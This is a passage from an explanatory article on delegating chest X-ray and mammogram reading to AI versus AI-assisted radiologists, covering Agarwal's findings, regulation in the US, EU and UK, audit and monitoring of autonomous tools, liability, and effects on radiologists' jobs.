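Martin reached a more hopeful result with all 227 radiologists by considering accuracy together with calibration, which is how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 percentage points more from the AI, roughly equal to the average gain. This makes sense, because radiologists need to know when they are likely to be wrong in order to know when to take advice. Among those of similar calibration, less accurate radiologists gained more.

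The result is still a weak basis for assigning work. The link with calibration was no longer statistically significant when Martin used only readings with the clinical history, only the first of the three experimental designs, or a different measure of calibration. The link is also only an association, so training radiologists to judge their own accuracy might not produce the same gain. In the fact-checking study, tailoring the policy to each person's effort, comprehension and early accuracy barely improved the forecasts.

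Choosing the right cases may do more for assistance than choosing the right readers. The November 2026 reanalysis of the X-ray data by Gao and colleagues shows how often assisted reading would be worthwhile:

| Charge per human reading | Finding (65 test X-rays) | AI alone | Unassisted radiologist | Assisted radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Airspace opacity | 4 | 39 | 22 |
| None | Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 14 | 4 | 47 |
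| 0.02 | Airspace opacity | 30 | 29 | 6 |
| 0.02 | Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 64 | 0 | 1 |

When human time is free, the rule assigns just over half of all cases to assisted reading, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that few cases should be read that way. However, most of those cases are for cardiomediastinal abnormality, where human reading did not improve the score. For airspace opacity, the rule favors unassisted over assisted radiologists at both prices, as Agarwal's rule does. The reanalysis excludes every reading made with the clinical history, so it understates what radiologists can add.

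### Is CheXpert too old?

CheXpert dates from 2019, and a hospital buying an AI today would get a better one, which is a good reason to distrust the exact shares in the X-ray study. A more accurate AI would make fewer of the uncertain predictions that misled radiologists, so its assistance might do less harm.

A better AI would not necessarily make assistance the best policy. Signal dependence neglect arises because the radiologist and the AI read the same film, which would still be true with a better AI. A better AI is also harder for a radiologist to beat, as the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show. If newer systems can also use the patient's clinical history, radiologists lose part of the information advantage that justified involving them. The objection therefore probably strengthens the case for automation, even if it weakens the case for hiding the AI's predictions.

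Newer versions of an AI may also improve more on some cancers than on others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares an older and a newer version of one mammography AI. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which the original screening had not caught, the share stayed at about 45%. On that evidence, a newer AI could take over more of the cases that radiologists already get right without getting much better at the ones they miss.

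## What would delegation change for human oversight and for radiologists' jobs?

If an AI takes over the cases that radiologists already get right, no human reads those images. European regulators have begun to allow this for chest X-rays and mammograms, but most approved tools still only assist a doctor.

### What regulators allow

By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Only a few are allowed to work without a doctor. The FDA holds these to a stricter standard because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed, as Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* explains. The maker must show that the software will reject any image outside its competence. One device that passed, IDx-DR, checks retinal photographs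 for diabetic eye disease, and only in adults not already diagnosed with it.

FDA authorization alone would not make delegation financially viable. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

The newest American tools keep that arrangement. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) describes two systems that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. The designation speeds up the FDA's review but is not an approval. A radiologist who edits these drafts sees the AI's answer on every case, so this is still blanket assistance. Agarwal and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings apply to generative AI.

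Europe has gone further by certifying ChestLink, made by the company Oxipit, to report on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, as AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* reported. Hospitals may still use it more cautiously. In a Norwegian pilot that Oxipit announced, it writes preliminary reports for radiologists.

In September 2026 Vara, a Berlin company, received a similar certificate for mammograms. Its AI reports the ones it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that the certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms, and that the company's main study tested a different use. That study of more than 460,000 women compared ordinary double reading with AI-supported double reading, according to MedTech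 Dive. Like the Swedish trial, it did not test selective automation. Vara does not expect screening programmes to switch right away.

British law is stricter. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that UK radiation rules require a human to sign off every report, so a hospital there cannot lawfully let an AI issue reports on its own.

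The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include most AI medical devices that need outside certification. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The article does not require a person to check every output. It does require two people to confirm each match in remote biometric identification, which suggests that lawmakers deliberately left out a case-by-case check for other systems.

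Vara therefore describes the requirement as a human "on the loop", who watches the system as a whole. Nobody has tested that reading, because Vara's certificate came under the EU's older rules for medical devices and the AI Act's high-risk duties are not yet in force. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products such as medical devices.

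### Is a human on every case a real check?

Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine an example that shows the appeal of a human check. If an AI finds 95% of the lung nodules on chest scans and radiologists find 90%, he said, the radiologist will still catch some of what the AI misses. If the AI's misses and the radiologist's were unrelated, the radiologist would catch nine-tenths of the nodules the AI missed, leaving only 0.5% of all nodules undetected.

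That arithmetic only works if the radiologist reads the scan as they would have without the AI's answer. In a 2004 trial that Works in Progress describes, breast specialists who used computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group without prompts found 68% on the same films. The gap was largest where the software had failed to mark the cancer. Many of the specialists using prompts seem to have taken the missing mark as reassurance. The software was primitive and the groups were small, so the gap may be a different size with current tools.

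More recent evidence is mixed. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes an experiment in which non-experts and primary care clinicians diagnosed skin diseases from images. Non-experts trusted the AI's written explanations whether or not the explanations were correct, and found vague ones more convincing. Wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians, who did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, without an explanation. This may not hold for radiologists. Knowable Magazine cites a study in which even experienced mammogram readers became much less accurate when the AI's prediction was wrong.

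Differences among radiologists partly explain why all this seems to conflict with Agarwal's finding that radiologists give the AI too little weight. When the team estimated the weights for each radiologist separately, some were more prone to automation bias and others to automation neglect.

A person can also follow wrong advice while giving the AI too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 40% chance of an opacity and would order follow-up above 33%. The AI's low prediction is independent evidence that should divide the odds by five, lowering the probability to 12%. With the weight of 0.26 from Agarwal's estimates, the radiologist lowers it only to 30%. That is still below the threshold, so they decide against follow-up. If this patient is one of the few the AI gets wrong, the radiologist has followed bad advice despite underweighting it.

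Even a perfect reasoner would sometimes follow wrong advice, because good evidence is sometimes misleading. An experiment that only counts how often people follow wrong advice therefore can't show that they trust the AI too much. It also has to count how often they reject good advice.

Largely regardless of which error dominates, a reviewer who has seen the AI's answer is not an independent check and may weigh that answer badly, so a rule that a human must review every case does not guarantee better decisions. Where the law requires a human decision, the fact-checking experiment suggests that showing the prediction is still better than hiding it. A hospital could get an independent check by having radiologists commit to a reading before they see the AI's. But it would then pay for a full human reading of every film, and someone would have to settle the disagreements.

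### Overseeing the system instead of each film

Agarwal's papers address who should decide each case but leave regulation and liability to future work, so most of what follows about oversight is other people's inference.

Under delegation, a hospital or regulator would openly set the thresholds once, deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed finding. Radiologists now make this decision privately, and those in Agarwal's experiment differed widely. With delegation, radiologists would read the uncertain cases, mostly without the AI prediction, and would not supervise the AI on those cases.

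Hospitals normally catch mistakes by comparing one radiologist's report with another's, but they can't do this for X-rays that no radiologist has read. As a safeguard, Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has cleared as normal. They don't think hospitals can rely on reports of harm, because staff rarely file them for medical devices.

Random audits are sound in principle but slow. To be 95% sure that the AI misses something important in fewer than one cleared film in 1,000, a hospital would have to audit about 3,000 cleared films and find no important misses. If the AI clears 100 films a day and radiologists check 5% of those, the audit takes 600 days, by which time the vendor may have updated the software. Hospitals could reach that number sooner by pooling their audits.

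Vara relies on continuous monitoring by its safety system, ATMON. The system tracks changes in mammography equipment, along with each site's cancer detection and recall rates, and returns the site to full human reading if the figures move outside set limits. This should catch a sudden failure, such as a new machine whose images the AI misreads. A gradual decline is harder to detect. In the Swedish trial, AI-supported screening found about six cancers per 1,000 women. At a clinic that screens 1,000 women a month, an AI that began to miss one cancer in ten would lower the monthly count by less than one, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Monitoring and audits therefore seem complementary, and a regulator would have reason to ask for both.

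Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, has taken the argument further with Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research. Their 2025 article in *Radiology* proposes three ways to separate the roles of AI and radiologists. In the first, the AI prepares the patient's clinical background before the radiologist interprets the scan. In the second, which AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* describes, the radiologist interprets the scan first and the AI turns the findings into a concise report. In the third, which Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* calls the case allocation model, a triage step gives some scans to the AI, some to radiologists and the rest to both, depending on how complex and clear they are.

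Case allocation is essentially delegation, and Agarwal's rule is one way to decide whether a radiologist or the AI reads each scan. The first two arrangements avoid the double-counting problem differently, since the human and the AI no longer judge the same image. Rajpurkar told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that radiologists are now "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it", as AuntMinnie reported. The proposal shares an author with Agarwal's papers, so it is not independent support for his conclusion. Rajpurkar also suggested to the RSNA that independent bodies might certify such systems, a role that Agarwal's papers do not include.

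### Objections to leaving films unread

Nash and colleagues cite studies in which AI tools tuned to clear normal chest X-rays caught more than 99% of abnormal ones but cleared only 28% to 67% of the normal ones. In a hospital where 400 of every 1,000 films are abnormal, such a tool would clear between 17% and 41% of all films and miss fewer than four abnormal ones per 1,000 films. That is less automation than the 49% in Agarwal's simulation, but the error rate might be acceptable, since people also make mistakes on an estimated 3% to 5% of images.

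These figures come from particular hospitals at particular times, and Works in Progress reports that a tool's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when it moves to a new hospital. An AI's flaw also repeats at every site that uses it, whereas a radiologist's bad habits affect only that radiologist's patients. These are good reasons to test the tool locally before any film goes unread by a radiologist, and to start with a low threshold.

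Liability is harder to solve with better engineering. The instructions for current radiology tools usually make the professional using them responsible, which makes little sense if no professional saw the film. Nash and colleagues say that some people would hold the manufacturer liable and others the hospital, and that the law is unsettled. Many US malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. The maker of IDx-DR gets around this by agreeing to cover damages from the software's errors, as long as the clinic follows the label exactly. A similar agreement could work for a tool that only clears normal X-rays under strict conditions.

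Keeping a radiologist on every case doesn't make liability simple either. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to carry the legal responsibility when an AI system causes harm, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer. Agarwal's team rejected fear of being sued as an explanation for some of the misuse they found. Radiologists with that fear might let the AI raise their suspicions but never lower them, whereas the participants did lower their probabilities when the AI was confident that nothing was there. But no participant could be sued over a patient in the experiment, so the fear may be stronger in practice.

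A patient can also be ill when their X-ray looks normal. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan despite a clear X-ray. An AI that sees only the image would miss this. Their proposed workflow lets the treating doctor ask for a radiologist's opinion, which helps if the doctor recognises the need. Restricting automation to screening, as Vara's certificate does, is a stronger protection because women without symptoms have less clinical context for the AI to miss.

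Radiologists who see mostly abnormal films may also lose their sense of what normal looks like, and trainees may never acquire it. Nash and colleagues argue this from experience and offer no measurements. They suggest mixing some normal films back into the worklist. If those films came from the ones the AI had cleared, and the radiologist didn't know which they were, reading them would be both practice and a blind audit of the AI.

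Patients may object even if all of this works. In a Royal College of Radiologists survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed letting it work alone. UK data protection law may give patients a right to opt out, and hospitals would then need to keep radiologists available to read those patients' scans.

### What would happen to radiologists' hours?

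Agarwal and colleagues describe AI and radiologists as substitutes on individual cases because giving a film to one usually removes the need for the other. They add that the two may be complements across the whole job, which combines many tasks. If so, AI would make the rest of a radiologist's work more valuable.

The effect on total hours depends on the share of cases the AI decides, the share of reading time those cases take up, and the share of the working day spent reading. Works in Progress cites a 2012 study of three hospitals that put the last share at 36%. As a reader of the article pointed out, the remaining hours in the study included teaching, hands-on procedures and meals, so the share would be higher for someone who mainly reads scans. The table therefore also shows an assumed share of 60%. In each row, the AI decides half of the cases.

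| Cases the AI shares with radiologists | Hours saved if reading is 36% of work | Hours saved if reading is 60% of work |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, at 10% of reading time | 1.8% | 3% |
| Chest X-rays, at 40% of reading time | 7.2% | 12% |
| Every kind of image | 18% | 30% |

Chest X-rays make up about 40% of diagnostic imaging by number, but radiologists read them much faster than CT or MRI scans, so the first row is probably the most realistic. Even that may be too high, because the films an AI can clear are mostly the quick ones. If they take half as long as the average film, every figure in the table halves. Teleradiologists, who made up most of Agarwal's participants, would be affected more than hospital staff because they do little besides reading.

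The cases left for radiologists would be harder. Nash and colleagues warn that a day of subtle and complex films could cause more fatigue and errors, and they suggest extra breaks. Radiologists paid by the scan would also earn less for the same hours without the quick normal films, unless their practice changed its rates.

Cheaper reading could lead doctors to order more scans. After Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT within a year. Those gains are far larger than most in the table. Yet demand for radiologists held up across the US as imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

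Delegation would protect radiologists' jobs less than digital images did. Radiologists still had to read every digital scan, so each extra scan meant more work for them. If the AI decides half of all chest X-rays alone, doctors would have to order twice as many for radiologists to read the same number as before. But some of the extra X-rays would lead to CT scans that still need a radiologist.

### Hinton's forecast and the job market

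Agarwal and colleagues open their paper with a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most, and ten years have now passed.

Hinton's forecast was partly right about reading images but wrong about jobs. CheXpert, released three years later, was more accurate on two findings than most of the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment. But Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in a decade and that their average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis, and he now expects radiologists to work with AI.

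Agarwal has been more modest in the press. He told The Wall Street Journal, in a comment quoted by MIT News, that AI models and radiologists each have "their own unique strengths and areas for improvement", which fits assistance and delegation equally well. The more specific recommendation in the paper is that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

The strong job market is weak evidence about what delegation would do, because hardly anyone has tried it. US payment rules have kept radiologists involved in every scan, so the past decade shows what happens to jobs when AI assists radiologists, not when it reads some scans in their place. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage have also raised demand for reasons unrelated to AI.

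The shortage of radiologists makes large job losses unlikely at first. Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. If the law changed to let an AI clear normal chest X-rays, hospitals would probably use the hours saved to reduce that backlog before they cut staff.
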